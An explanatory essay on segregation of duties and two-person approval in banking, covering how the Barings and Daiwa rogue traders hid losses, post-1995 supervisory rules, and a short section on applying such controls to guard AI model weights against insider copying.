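# Segregation of duties in banking, the rogue-trader losses, and what they teach about controlling AI model weights

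## What segregation of duties is and how a trade is checked

Segregation of duties is the internal control principle of splitting a transaction's steps among several people, so that no one person controls enough of them to misuse the organisation's money and hide it. It also guards against honest mistakes, because a second person working from separate records tends to notice a wrong figure.

Banks rely on segregation of duties most heavily in trading. A trader can bind a bank to a large contract in seconds, and the bank learns what it has agreed to largely from records that other people keep. Barings, where one employee ran both the trading and the settlement of the trades, failed in 1995 and became the standard illustration of the principle. But some large losses since then happened even though the bank had separate control staff, because the trader got past them, as at Société Générale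 in 2008 and UBS in 2011. More recently, AI companies have begun using related rules to decide who may copy their most valuable files.

### The steps of a transaction

Most transactions have five steps. Someone authorises the deal, or sets limits within which others may deal. Someone executes it, and someone records it in the books. Someone holds the asset, which in a bank usually means the power to pay out cash or release securities. Finally, someone reconciles, which means comparing two records of the same thing kept by different people, such as the bank's ledger and a broker's statement. A difference between the two is called a *break*.

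Some pairs of steps are dangerous when one person does both. An employee who holds cash and also records it can take some and lower the recorded balance to match. An employee who executes deals and records them can leave one out, or can enter a *fictitious trade*, which has no real party on the other side. An employee who records and reconciles can hide a mismatch between two records by altering one to fit the other. Combining authorising and executing is also dangerous, though misuse is easier to catch. The employee can approve a deal far too big for the bank, but everyone else will still see it in an accurate ledger the next morning.

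### Two-person approval

Two-person approval means that a second person must consent to a single act before it happens. It is also called dual control, four-eyes, maker-checker, two-party control and multi-party authorization. It differs from segregation of duties, though people often treat them as the same thing. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, has a separate entry for each. Under separation of duties, an organisation divides functions among different people or roles. For instance, the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions. Under dual authorization, a command runs only when two authorised people approve it.

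The RGL250, a sealed hand-held device from the 1980s, enforced the approval rule for payments. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) reports that financial institutions had several thousand in use. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, then two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, read it on the screen and approved it in either order. The device computed an eight-digit code only after both had approved, and the code proved to the receiving branch that the instruction was genuine and unaltered. Each morning the managers activated one or two officers from each team, so a dishonest officer could not count on having a particular partner.

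Requiring two approvals stops a lone officer from sending money, but it doesn't establish whether the bank owed the money. Both officers look at the same screen, so a plausible lie typed in by the clerk can fool them both. A reconciler works later from a record the clerk did not write, and so can expose a false payment after it has been made. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US congressional audit office's rulebook for federal agencies, gives priority to prevention. NIST, however, warns organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where safety may depend on an immediate response.

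### One futures trade, from order to profit report

A futures contract is an agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a bank's trader buys ten contracts on a share index that stands at 1,000 points. Each contract gains or loses $10 for every point the index moves, so the bank makes or loses $100 a point.

The US Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), written for bank examiners, sets out who should do what with such a trade. Authorisation comes before the order. According to its *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, senior management should set risk limits with the board's approval, and the trader should check that the purchase falls within them.

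Traders make up the *front office*, which executes trades. A trader places the order, then records the time, instrument, amount, price and other party on a ticket or screen. Traders also keep a running list of their own deals, called the blotter. The ticket then goes to the *back office*, the staff who confirm, settle and record trades. The trader takes no further part in the processing, except to check daily positions against the back office's figures. Many banks also have a *middle office*, which supports the traders day to day and does the first checks on positions and profits.

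The back office verifies the ticket and enters the trade in the ledger. It then checks the terms directly with the other party, which is called *confirmation*. For a private contract, the two banks send each other the details, and the manual says each message should go to a department outside the trading room. For futures, the statement from the exchange's clearing house or the bank's broker serves much the same purpose.

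The back office then handles *margin*, the cash that an exchange or broker requires to cover possible losses on open positions. The broker might require $5,000 at the start and then collect any loss in cash each evening. The back office checks each demand against the position in the ledger before paying it, and also reconciles the ledger with the broker's full statement. When the trader sells the contracts, or when they expire, the back office handles settlement, in which the final cash changes hands and the position is removed from the books.

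The middle office or a financial control team produces the profit report by taking the closing price from the exchange and recalculating what the position is worth. Traders make the same calculation all day for their own use, but the Federal Reserve insists that their figures should not become the official ones, and that someone independent of trading should prepare the reports senior management reads.

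The manual tells examiners to make sure that traders do not confirm trades, revalue positions, make ledger entries, resolve disputes or control margin payments. Duties must also be separated within the back office. Confirmation and reconciliation should be done by different people, and accounting entries and payments should be handled by different people with different bosses. Examiners are also to watch staff at work, since an organisation chart may show duties as separate when the same person performs them in practice.

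### How a $3,000 loss shows, and how it stays hidden

The index falls 30 points to 970, so ten contracts at $10 a point lose $3,000. If everyone does their job, the broker asks for $3,000, the back office matches that demand to the ten contracts in the ledger, and the profit report shows the loss the same evening.

Suppose the trader wants to hide it. The trader enters a fictitious trade, recording a private sale of the same exposure at 1,000 to a customer who does not exist.

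| Record | Real purchase | Invented sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the ledger | +10 contracts | −10 contracts | 0 |
| Profit with the index at 970 | −$3,000 | +$3,000 | $0 |
| Cash | −$3,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Broker's statement | 10 contracts bought | nothing | 10 contracts bought |
| Confirmation from the other party | received | none | one missing |

The profit report now shows zero. The middle office made no arithmetical mistake and used the right closing price, but the ledger contains a false entry. The ledger and the profit figure both depend on what the trader typed, while the cash demand, the broker's statement and the customer's confirmation come from outside the bank. These outside checks reveal a problem, because the bank has paid out $3,000 on a position that has supposedly lost nothing, and the customer has not confirmed the trade.

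A trader who also controls those records can hide the loss. If he handles confirmations, he can forge the customer's reply, and if he handles the reconciliation, he can mark the broker's statement as matched. The cash is harder to hide because the broker must be paid every evening, but a trader who can also make ledger entries can record the $3,000 as money the customer owes. Cash falls by $3,000, receivables rise by $3,000, and the books balance. The loss stays hidden until somebody calls the customer. If the index falls to 900 in the meantime, the loss grows to $10,000.

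The manual describes a simpler fraud. A trader makes a contract, mails the original confirmation to the other party, destroys every copy, and intercepts the reply. The bank now has a position that nobody else there knows about. When the trader closes the position, he or she writes a ticket for the missing contract and submits it with the closing trade, so that the two cancel and no position appears open. An independent department that opened the incoming confirmations would catch this at once. Serially numbered forms would also catch it, though more slowly, if someone had to account for each missing number.

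Neither safeguard works by itself. Examiners look for trades that have gone more than 15 days without confirmation, which allows for replies that are late for innocent reasons. When a discrepancy is small, the manual lets the back office pass a copy to the trader to resolve with the other side, because the trader talks to them every day. This is practical, but it lets the person being checked explain the discrepancy. In the example, the trader might say that the customer will pay at the end of the month, and even a clerk in a separate office might believe it. Margin calls help only with contracts that involve them, and an exchange's published prices help only with contracts that trade there. A contract tailored to one customer may have no market price, so its valuation depends on assumptions that a trader can influence.

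### Two statements from computing

Computer scientists faced the same problem once many people began to share one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, *separation of privilege*, holds that a lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one. Two different people or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. Despite its name, separation of privilege is closer to two-person approval than to segregation of duties, because both keys authorize the same act.

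David Clark and David Wilson came closer to the banker's idea in 1987, in a paper comparing commercial with military computer security. Military rules had concentrated on who may read a secret, while businesses worried more about who could alter a record. Clark and Wilson found two devices central to commercial practice. One is the *well-formed transaction*, in which an employee can change an account balance only by running a procedure that controls the change, for example by debiting one account whenever it credits another. Someone must first certify that the procedure leaves the books in a valid state. The system then keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and writes every run to a log that allows additions but no deletions.

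The other device is separation of duty. Clark and Wilson added a rule, which trading floors don't usually spell out, that whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it. This matters because the person who decides what counts as a proper transaction can be as dangerous as the person who holds the cash. Without the rule, a programmer could write a payment routine with a hidden flaw, certify it and then use it.

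Their reason for separating duties is that a computer can check that its records agree with one another, but has no direct way to check that they agree with the world. The invented sale above, for example, passes every internal test of arithmetic but corresponds to nothing outside the bank. As Nash and Poland summarise the argument, an organisation checks its records against the world indirectly, by splitting an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each one.

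Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Suppose an invoice must be entered, verified and authorised for payment. Under *static separation*, clerks only enter invoices, purchasing officers only verify them and supervisors only authorise them. Nash and Poland object that in real offices an idle purchasing officer will help with a backlog of data entry, and a supervisor may verify an awkward invoice. A well-run office instead uses *dynamic separation*, under which nobody does more than one step on the same invoice. An officer who entered invoice 17 may not verify it, but may verify invoice 18.

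A computer can enforce this by attaching a label to each invoice that records who performed each step, and by refusing to let anyone already named perform another step. If the system checks only job titles, and officers may both enter and verify invoices, the same officer can do both for one invoice.

Even the dynamic rule can be too strict when colleagues are out at lunch. The only person in the office with authority for the next step may have already done an earlier step on the same invoice. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules make the invoice wait until a colleague returns, staff will break them, for example by borrowing passwords. They suggest letting a second employee repeat the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like crossing out a signature on a paper form and signing again. The first employee can then do the later step. For trading, banks keep the static form, and everything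 on the Federal Reserve's list of things a trader may not do is static. This makes sense because two traders who confirmed each other's deals would satisfy a dynamic rule, but each would have a motive to check the other's deals leniently.

### What the principle assumes

The case for requiring a second person is partly arithmetic. Suppose one employee in a hundred would cheat if given the chance. If a fraud needs two people, and their honesty is unrelated, the odds fall to one in ten thousand. But the figure used for the second person should be the chance that the checker lets a fraud through when the first person attempts one. If the checker misses half of all frauds, the odds are one in two hundred, and if the checker signs everything, they are one in a hundred, the same as with no checker.

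Keeping that second figure low depends first on independence. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for the state's agencies, states the assumption that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one. *Collusion* here means two or more people cooperating to defeat a control that relies on their independence. It becomes more likely when the same two people work together for years, so NIST suggests rotating the duty of approval. A shared boss or bonus can weaken independence without any conspiracy, so the manual says risk managers should report outside the trading groups and have pay that does not conflict with their job. For offices so small that one person performs every role, Missouri's guideline calls instead for closer vetting and more auditing.

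The checker must also understand the trades they check. The Federal Reserve wants back-office staff competent enough to be "a viable check and balance" to the traders, and the manual warns banks against letting the trading staff be the only people who can evaluate market risk. Meeting this standard is harder than matching records. A clerk can confirm that the price agrees on two documents without knowing why a trader would hold two enormous positions that cancel out, which may be the more important thing to check.

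Finally, the checker has to be able to refuse. A trader who wants to exceed a limit should first get approval from a senior manager outside the trading area. An officer independent of trading should settle discrepancies, and a senior operations officer should review a log of them. These rules establish who handles an objection, but staff still need the courage to raise one. A junior clerk who holds up a profitable trader's business will want to know that a manager will back them.

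### Model weights

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model work. A large model has many billions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards. The threat includes *insiders*, people with legitimate access who misuse it or whose access someone else has taken over.

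Moving the weights is the act to control because the developer has no control over a copy outside its systems. NIST notes that, in general, an organisation can directly protect information only while it is inside the organisation's own system. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a leak could substitute for preventing one. Their example of where it might was a tactical plan, since an army that knows the enemy has its plan can draw up another and make the stolen one worthless. Stolen weights still work after the developer discovers the theft. The developer cannot recover them, so it has no equivalent to a bank closing a hidden position and counting the loss.

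This explains the interest in controls that act before or during a transfer, such as two-person approval and *egress limits*, which cap how fast data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. With a cap of ten gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file would take a hundred days to get out. That leaves time to notice the transfer, provided that somebody other than the sender is watching.

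## Barings and Daiwa, 1995: one person on both sides

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of trades made in Singapore by one employee, Nick Leeson. He ran both trading and settlement at Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary, and used his control of settlement to hide what he was doing as a trader. The British government announced an inquiry the next day, and the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) appeared in July. In September, Daiwa, a large Japanese bank, told US regulators that a trader at its New York branch had lost more than $1 billion. He too controlled records that should have exposed him, and he had gone undetected for more than four times as long as Leeson.

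### The business Barings thought it had

Leeson became general manager and head trader of the Singapore company in 1992. At first the company only carried out orders for other Barings companies and their clients. From 1993 he also traded with the bank's own money, but his bosses allowed him only a form of arbitrage that Barings called *switching*.

Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, and the two prices sometimes differed. If the contract stood at 19,000 in Osaka and 19,020 in Singapore, a switcher would buy one contract in Osaka and sell two in Singapore, where contracts were half the size. When the prices were equal again, the switcher would have gained 20 points, or ¥20,000, whether the index had risen or fallen. Because the gains are so small, switchers need very large positions, but every purchase has a matching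 sale, so a fall in the market should cost the bank almost nothing.

Leeson left his positions unmatched, buying and selling futures as bets on the market. He also sold options, which Barings had never allowed him to do. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry at length, dates his unauthorised trading to almost the start of his time in Singapore.

### Account 88888

Futures brokers keep an *error account* for trades that they can't immediately match to a customer. Normally a compliance officer investigates each trade, and senior staff see a report. Leeson's office set up error account 88888 in July 1992. Within days he had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London, and it stayed out of them until the collapse. The account still appeared in one file that London received, which listed margin. SIMEX's records listed the account as a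 client account of Barings in London.

Leeson put his unauthorised trades in account 88888, which he also used to make switching look profitable. His main tool was the *cross trade*, in which one member of the exchange is both buyer and seller. SIMEX allowed this when a member held matching orders for two accounts, as long as the member first called out the price three times and nobody else took it.

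On 20 January 1995 Leeson crossed 6,984 Nikkei contracts between 88888 and an account that held switching trades for Barings in Tokyo. The price on the exchange floor was 18,950. On his instructions, settlement staff then split the trade in the company's books and changed the prices so that they averaged 19,019. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the extra 69 points moved about ¥240 million of profit into the switching account and left 88888 with an equal loss. Four more cross trades over the next six days brought the net transfer to ¥2,245 million. Splitting the trades made it look to Tokyo as though Leeson had found good prices at several moments during the day.

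This left 88888 with a deficit visible whenever the company closed its books, so Leeson had to bring the balance to zero on those dates. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later High Court case against the company's auditors, explains how he did it. At the end of September 1992 he got Barings' London securities company to send a payment. It arrived on 1 October, but he credited it to 88888 as money received on 30 September. He did the same in December. From February 1993 he had staff make false entries at the end of most months and reverse them the next day.

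Leeson also sold options to hide the losses. The buyer of an option pays a premium, and he credited the premiums to account 88888, which shrank its deficit on paper while the bank took on a new obligation. At the end of December 1994 he used an option trade that had never happened for the same purpose. Auditors from Coopers & Lybrand then asked about $83 million that a US firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, apparently owed. According to *Collapse of Barings*, a history from Singapore's National Library Board, he satisfied them with an invented story and a doctored payment statement.

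Clerks entered the altered prices and the month-end entries for Leeson, and he had standing instructions for them to shred one copy of the 88888 paperwork and give him the other, as Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, using documents prepared for the bank's administrators. The office had separate people for separate tasks, but they all took orders from the trader.

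### How the losses grew

The inquiry's figures, which *Not Just One Man* reproduces, put the profits that Leeson reported beside his real results.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |
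| After closing all positions | | | £927 million |

Three-quarters of the £827 million loss came in the last eight weeks. By late 1994 Leeson had sold tens of thousands of Nikkei options in pairs. Each pair combined a call, which pays its buyer if the index rises above a set level, with a put, which pays if the index falls below that level. The seller keeps most of the premium if the index hardly moves, but can lose many times the premium if it moves far. Most of Leeson's options had set levels between 18,500 and 20,000, and the Nikkei was well within that range in early January 1995.

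An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January. Three days later Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts, perhaps because he thought the market had overreacted, or to prop up the index and protect his options. The next trading day the Nikkei fell 1,000 points. He kept buying, and by 22 February account 88888 held almost 61,000 contracts. At that size, each further fall of 100 points cost about ¥3 billion ($30 million).

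His losses rose unevenly. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the inquiry's findings, notes that at one point in early February he had recovered everything he had lost since New Year. Then all his markets moved against him at once, and a quarter of the bank's eventual gross loss came on a single day.

### The warnings inside the bank

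In August 1994, six months before the collapse, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's control of both offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They wanted him to give up four duties: supervising the back-office team, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the bank that held the company's cash. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop all four immediately. He stopped none of them, and nobody in London checked. Senior managers also rejected a full-time treasury and risk manager for Singapore, saying there was not enough work for one.

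The profits were a warning too. Anyone can see a price gap between two open exchanges, and larger rivals with bigger trading teams should have competed most of it away. Yet at one point Barings' managers acknowledged that Leeson's arbitrage brought in more than 60 per cent of the revenue of the group's worldwide derivatives business. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Senior managers assumed the money came mostly from Nikkei arbitrage, although the reported figures for 1994 showed about five times as much from Japanese government bonds.

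Someone clearly responsible for Leeson might have asked about this. He had local managers in Singapore and product managers elsewhere, and each thought another was watching him. James Bax, the regional manager, believed Leeson answered to London on both trading and settlement. Mary Walz, a product head in London, thought Fernando Gueler in Tokyo supervised his daily trading, while Gueler had heard from their boss, Ron Baker, that Leeson now reported to London. In his account, published in The Independent as *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, Leeson called the structure bizarre and recalled that it let him run his own show.

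Even a direct question about the secret account did not reach anyone who would investigate. On 11 January 1995 SIMEX wrote to the Singapore company that account 88888 had a margin shortfall of about $116 million and that staff could not explain the problem when Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and no copy went to the heads of operations in London.

### The cash that London sent

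Leeson could falsify nearly every record in his own office, but SIMEX still required margin in cash. He also lied to the exchange to reduce the amount it demanded. According to administrators' documents quoted by The Independent, he arranged for positions in account 88888 to be offset against those in another account before SIMEX's system calculated the margin, so that less appeared to be due. But the losses were too big to hide this way, and margin still had to be paid.

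At first Leeson used customers' money without their knowledge. SIMEX rules required brokers to collect much more margin from customers than the brokers had to deposit with the exchange, and he used the surplus. By early 1994 he needed more, so he began asking London for US dollars that he did not link to any particular customer. London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of December 1994, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the total on the eve of the collapse was twice the Barings group's capital.

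The accounts in London correctly recorded that this money had been sent, but the reasons given for sending it were false. The London office believed that some of it supported the bank's own switching and that the rest was short-term loans to clients who had not yet sent their margin.

Neither reason made sense at this scale. A matched position that loses money in Singapore makes about the same amount in Osaka, so apart from deposits and delays, the cash paid to one exchange should come back from the other. As for the loans, Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor, told Parliament that Barings seemed to be lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of debates. The bank's credit committee had never formally reviewed these advances. By 24 February, London had recovered only $50 million of the $540 million it had sent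 to cover clients' positions. A careful manager would have wanted to know whether Barings had made huge unsecured loans to clients it could not identify or, if the clients weren't real, had lost the money itself.

From November 1994 the requests were usually for round sums, divided equally between the bank's own positions and those of its clients. The inquiry considered it impossible for genuine margin calls to split 50:50 on most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that the coincidence made him distrust the figures, but he put it down to poor bookkeeping. David Hughes, the treasury department manager, also thought the split could not be right. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a senior settlements clerk from London, discovered that a clerk in Singapore knew the day's total and invented figures that added up to it.

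London could have checked much earlier by entering Leeson's reported positions into the standard program SIMEX used to calculate margin and comparing the result with the amount he requested. In a separate report, the Singapore government's inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, went further and found that the London securities company received daily details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

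Instead, the amount London could not reconcile rose from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995, Gleeson and Eisenhammer reported. Hawes went to Singapore in October 1994 to question Leeson, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. Hawes suggested another visit in November, repeated in January that it was important, and went on 6 February, and the payments continued throughout this period.

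A legal limit might have stopped the transfers even though asking questions had not. UK banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure of more than 25 per cent of their capital. In 1993 the Bank gave Barings an informal concession, and it then took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry called the delay unacceptable but could not determine whether it had contributed to the collapse. It did conclude, in a passage quoted by The Independent, that the London managers' failure to look thoroughly into the transfers "played a major part in the collapse".

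### What the inquiry concluded

The inquiry blamed the collapse mainly on individuals who had failed to do their jobs. Many people had at first blamed derivatives, which had a reputation for being too complicated for bank directors to follow, but Leeson's contracts were standard ones, listed on exchanges with public prices. Futures and options did let him take far more risk for each pound of cash than most other markets would have.

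It gave five lessons for management. Managers must fully understand the businesses they run. Every activity must have someone clearly responsible for it, and everyone concerned must know who that is. Clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any control system. Every business needs relevant controls, including risk managers who are independent of it. Finally, top management and the audit committee must make sure that people quickly fix any serious weaknesses that an audit finds. Only the third lesson is about splitting Leeson's job, but the fifth was just as relevant because the auditors had already recommended the split.

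The courts took a similar view of the managers. According to *Directors' Duties*, a case study of the proceedings that barred some of them from running companies, the judge found that they had left Leeson in full control of both offices, never objectively assessed his activities despite the unusual profits, and never challenged his growing requests for funds. The judge disqualified Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, for four years, Anthony Gamby for five and Baker for six, all for incompetence.

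Leeson declined to cooperate with the British inquiry, and legal obstacles kept many of the Singapore documents from its board, so the board could not determine his motives or even whether he had acted alone. The Independent reported that the Singapore inspectors were harsher, alleging that Peter Norris, the chief executive, and Bax had tried to cover up the discrepancy that the auditors found in January 1995. If the inspectors were right, other people were helping to conceal the problem during the weeks when the bank lost most of the money.

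### Daiwa's New York branch

Toshihide Iguchi joined Daiwa in New York in 1976 and was trading US government bonds by the mid-1980s. The branch also had a *custody* business, which held bonds for customers and recorded who owned them. Traders normally have no access to custody accounts, but Iguchi controlled both trading and custody. After the loss became public, the bank's president said Iguchi had "created a system where he was in charge of everything", according to Inter Press Service.

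His first loss, in 1983, was about $200,000. To cover this and later losses, he sold bonds belonging to Daiwa and its customers out of the custody accounts and falsified the records to hide the sales. Customers still expected interest on their missing bonds, so he needed a steady supply of cash, though the amounts were small compared with the value of the bonds. Prosecutors counted about 30,000 unauthorised transactions.

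US officials put Daiwa's loss at $1.1 billion, but accounts differ slightly on how long it went on. *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer, 1995), testimony to Congress by the chairman of the US deposit insurer, dates it from 1983 to September 1995. GAO refers to 11 years, and Iguchi told the court that he had covered up losses for 12. GAO blamed weak internal controls, including inadequate segregation of duties in trading and in electronic transfers of funds.

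Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told a Senate committee that US examiners had instructed Daiwa between 1992 and 1994 to stop letting Iguchi both trade securities and account for the trades (Los Angeles Times, *Banking & Finance*, 1995). The examiners had treated his dual role as a weakness to correct, and had not focused on the possibility that he was already using it to hide the misuse of customers' money. Greenspan conceded that they had missed some clues.

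Helfer testified that senior managers at Daiwa's branch then told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated custody from trading, but continued to operate without the separation. The Independent reported an allegation that managers sent the traders to another office whenever examiners were due and disguised the trading floor as a store room.

No control caught Iguchi before he confessed in a letter to the bank's president in July 1995. Senior managers then hid the loss. They told Japan's finance ministry on 8 August but did not tell the Federal Reserve until 18 September. In the meantime they had Iguchi keep selling bonds, partly to pay the interest on those he had already sold. Daiwa said it feared that if the news came out, he would flee or kill himself and nobody would learn what had happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995)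 reports that when he pleaded guilty in October, he accused at least two senior managers of urging him to continue the cover-up, which the bank denied.

In October regulators also learned that Daiwa Trust, a separate US subsidiary, had lost about $97 million on trading between 1984 and 1987, and that managers had moved the losses to companies offshore. Examiners visited Daiwa Trust ten times between 1984 and 1994 and criticised its controls every time, but neither they nor its outside auditors found the losses. Helfer explained that examiners work largely from a bank's own books and what its officers tell them, so managers who falsify both can mislead them for years. In November the authorities ordered Daiwa to close all its US banking operations.

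### Why one lasted eleven years and the other less than three

Leeson hid his trading for about two and a half years, and Iguchi hid his for more than eleven. The difference came mainly from where each man got his money. Leeson controlled the records but not enough cash. Whenever the Nikkei fell, he had to ask London for more, and each request gave somebody there a chance to refuse. Iguchi could sell assets that his own branch held. He did not need head office to send him hundreds of millions of dollars, so head office saw no growing demand for cash that it might have questioned.

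The two cases also differed in their outside records. SIMEX had its own list of Leeson's positions and its own calculation of what he owed, and it wrote to Barings when the two did not match. A custody customer's main record of its bonds is the custodian's statement, so Daiwa's customers had little reason to suspect anything as long as the statements looked right and the interest came on time.

Iguchi also lost money more slowly. His $1.1 billion in losses averaged roughly $100 million a year, about as much as his branch reported in profits. Leeson lost about three times as much in his last two months as in all the time before. Daiwa's size mattered only at the end. With £125 billion of assets, the group could absorb its loss of about £700 million, while Barings, with capital of around £350 million, could not survive a loss of £927 million.

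Iguchi still had to be present almost all the time, because a colleague covering his desk for two weeks would have had to answer customers' questions from records that did not match the bonds. Time's *A Blown Billion* describes him as taking few holidays, and only several days at a time. US regulators had long urged banks to make staff take two uninterrupted weeks away for this reason, and examiners had repeatedly criticised Daiwa Trust for not requiring it. Banks can apply the rule at little cost and without suspecting anyone.

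### Would separation alone have saved Barings?

Separating the two roles would probably have saved Barings if the separation had been genuine and had come when the auditors asked for it. Leeson's methods depended on settlement staff who obeyed him. A back-office head who answered to someone else would have had no reason to change prices after a trade or to reverse the same entries every month, and would have received SIMEX's statements directly. There would still have been time if such a person had started in the autumn of 1994. The hidden loss was £208 million at the end of December, and the Reserve Bank of Australia judged that Barings might have survived its discovery then. *Not Just One Man* puts the point of no return at the end of January, and the Australian account puts it in February.

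But Hawes, Hughes and the settlements staff in London already worked independently of Leeson. They controlled the money he needed and kept sending it, even though several of them thought his figures were wrong. Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlements in London, recalled that they used to joke about sending somebody's mother to run the Singapore back office because Leeson was so busy. A new back-office head in Singapore would have made little difference if that person had accepted explanations as readily as London did. Société Générale had separate control staff, and they accepted a trader's explanations before its loss in 2008.

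The High Court case against the Singapore auditors, Deloitte & Touche, adds to these doubts. The judge found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person in charge of both offices, and that this raised the risk of unauthorised trading only slightly. That finding concerned what an auditor ought to have suspected in 1992 and 1993, so it does not show that separation was useless. His ruling on the cause of the later losses is stronger evidence. He found that the auditors had been negligent, because they accepted the backdated payment from October 1992 and overlooked a sign in the 1993 balance sheet that the company was trading for itself. But he held that their negligence no longer mattered by the end of April 1994, because London was itself enabling the fraud by sending dollars it should have investigated. He reduced the damages for the period before that date because Barings was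 also at fault, by 50 per cent at first and by 80 per cent for the first four months of 1994.

Splitting Leeson's job on paper would not have been enough either. He was general manager of the whole company, and a settlements chief who depended on him for salary and bonus might have given in to him. Daiwa told its regulators that it had made this kind of split, but its trader carried on as before.

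A check on the cash could have worked even with Leeson in both jobs. Barings in London only had to withhold the next transfer until someone had matched his request to positions that SIMEX confirmed. Leeson could not have made the two match, and SIMEX would not have waited long for its money.

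## Rules after 1995, and two banks whose back offices did not check

Bank supervisors were asking for independent control staff before Barings collapsed in February 1995. In July 1994, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from the main financial countries, issued guidelines on managing the risks of derivatives. Luxembourg's supervisor, the Institut Monétaire Luxembourgeois (IML), sent them to every bank in the country in June 1995 as an annex to its circular, *Rules for the management of risks associated with derivative activities* (1995).

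Under the guidelines, internal auditors should check that traders are separate from the staff who run controls and manage risk, and that the two groups have separate reporting lines. A manager who understands the business but does not trade should oversee it. Banks should also ask whether the prices they use to value positions come from independent sources. The Committee wanted risk and control staff to understand every derivative the bank traded, and did not want their pay to depend too closely on trading profits. Leeson's two jobs in Singapore broke the most basic of these rules, that traders should not also run controls.

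The Committee drew its guidelines from the practice of large international banks and accepted that perhaps no bank would follow them precisely. The IML, however, tied the guidelines to its own rules of October 1993 and required internal auditors to make sure that each bank separated its front office, middle office, back office and accounting. It also told external auditors to assess each bank's compliance in their reports, starting with financial years that ended on 31 December 1995.

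### The 1998 framework

The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) covers internal controls as a whole. The sixth of its thirteen principles is that an effective control system needs appropriate segregation of duties, and that banks must not give staff conflicting responsibilities. Banks should identify areas of potential conflict of interest, minimise them, and have someone independent monitor them carefully.

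The Committee wanted duties segregated because supervisors who looked into large bank losses typically found poor segregation among the main causes. It also applied the principle outside trading. For example, one person should not both approve a payment and make it, or both assess a borrower's paperwork and monitor the loan, unless other controls make up for the conflict. The Committee also wanted banks to review key employees' duties from time to time, because someone can end up with a dangerous combination of tasks without anyone planning it.

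### Why two weeks away can expose a fraud

In December 1996 the US Federal Reserve sent the banks it supervised its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), citing recent trading losses caused by illegal activity. Under the guidance, employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, should spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties.

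Most frauds inside a bank need constant upkeep, as Iguchi's did at Daiwa. For example, a trader who hides a loss behind an invented trade due on Friday has to replace it with a new one every Friday. If he is away one week, no money arrives, and the colleague covering his desk calls the supposed customer, who knows nothing about the trade.

This works only if the colleague takes over the work. The Federal Reserve called it "of primary importance" that another employee process the absent person's daily work, since if it piles up, he could hide any irregularities when he returns. Banks must also cut off his remote access, and nobody may carry out instructions he phones in.

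The guidance treats two weeks as a minimum and also calls for an absence long enough for all pending transactions to clear, because a fake trade with a month to run may need no attention during a two-week absence. Small banks may rotate assignments instead of requiring leave. Managers may grant exceptions, but they should document each one and tell the internal auditors.

### Which of these texts bind

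Neither Basel text binds a bank by itself. The Committee issues guidelines to national supervisors, who decide what to do with them. The 1998 framework still has influence. The Committee lists it as current, and Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) shows it among the reference documents for the version of the Committee's core principle on internal control that took effect in April 2024.

The American leave rule is also guidance. *Why Two Weeks?*, a BankersOnline question-and-answer page for US bankers, reports that no law or Federal Reserve regulation requires the absence, citing a Federal Reserve contact who asked the legal department there. Banks could not treat the guidance as optional, however, because the Federal Reserve told any bank without such a policy to adopt one promptly, and its examiners visit banks. The Federal Reserve revised the guidance in October 2025 only to remove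 references to reputational risk.

The Luxembourg circular comes closest of the four texts to a binding rule, because it instructs banks directly and has their auditors report on whether they comply.

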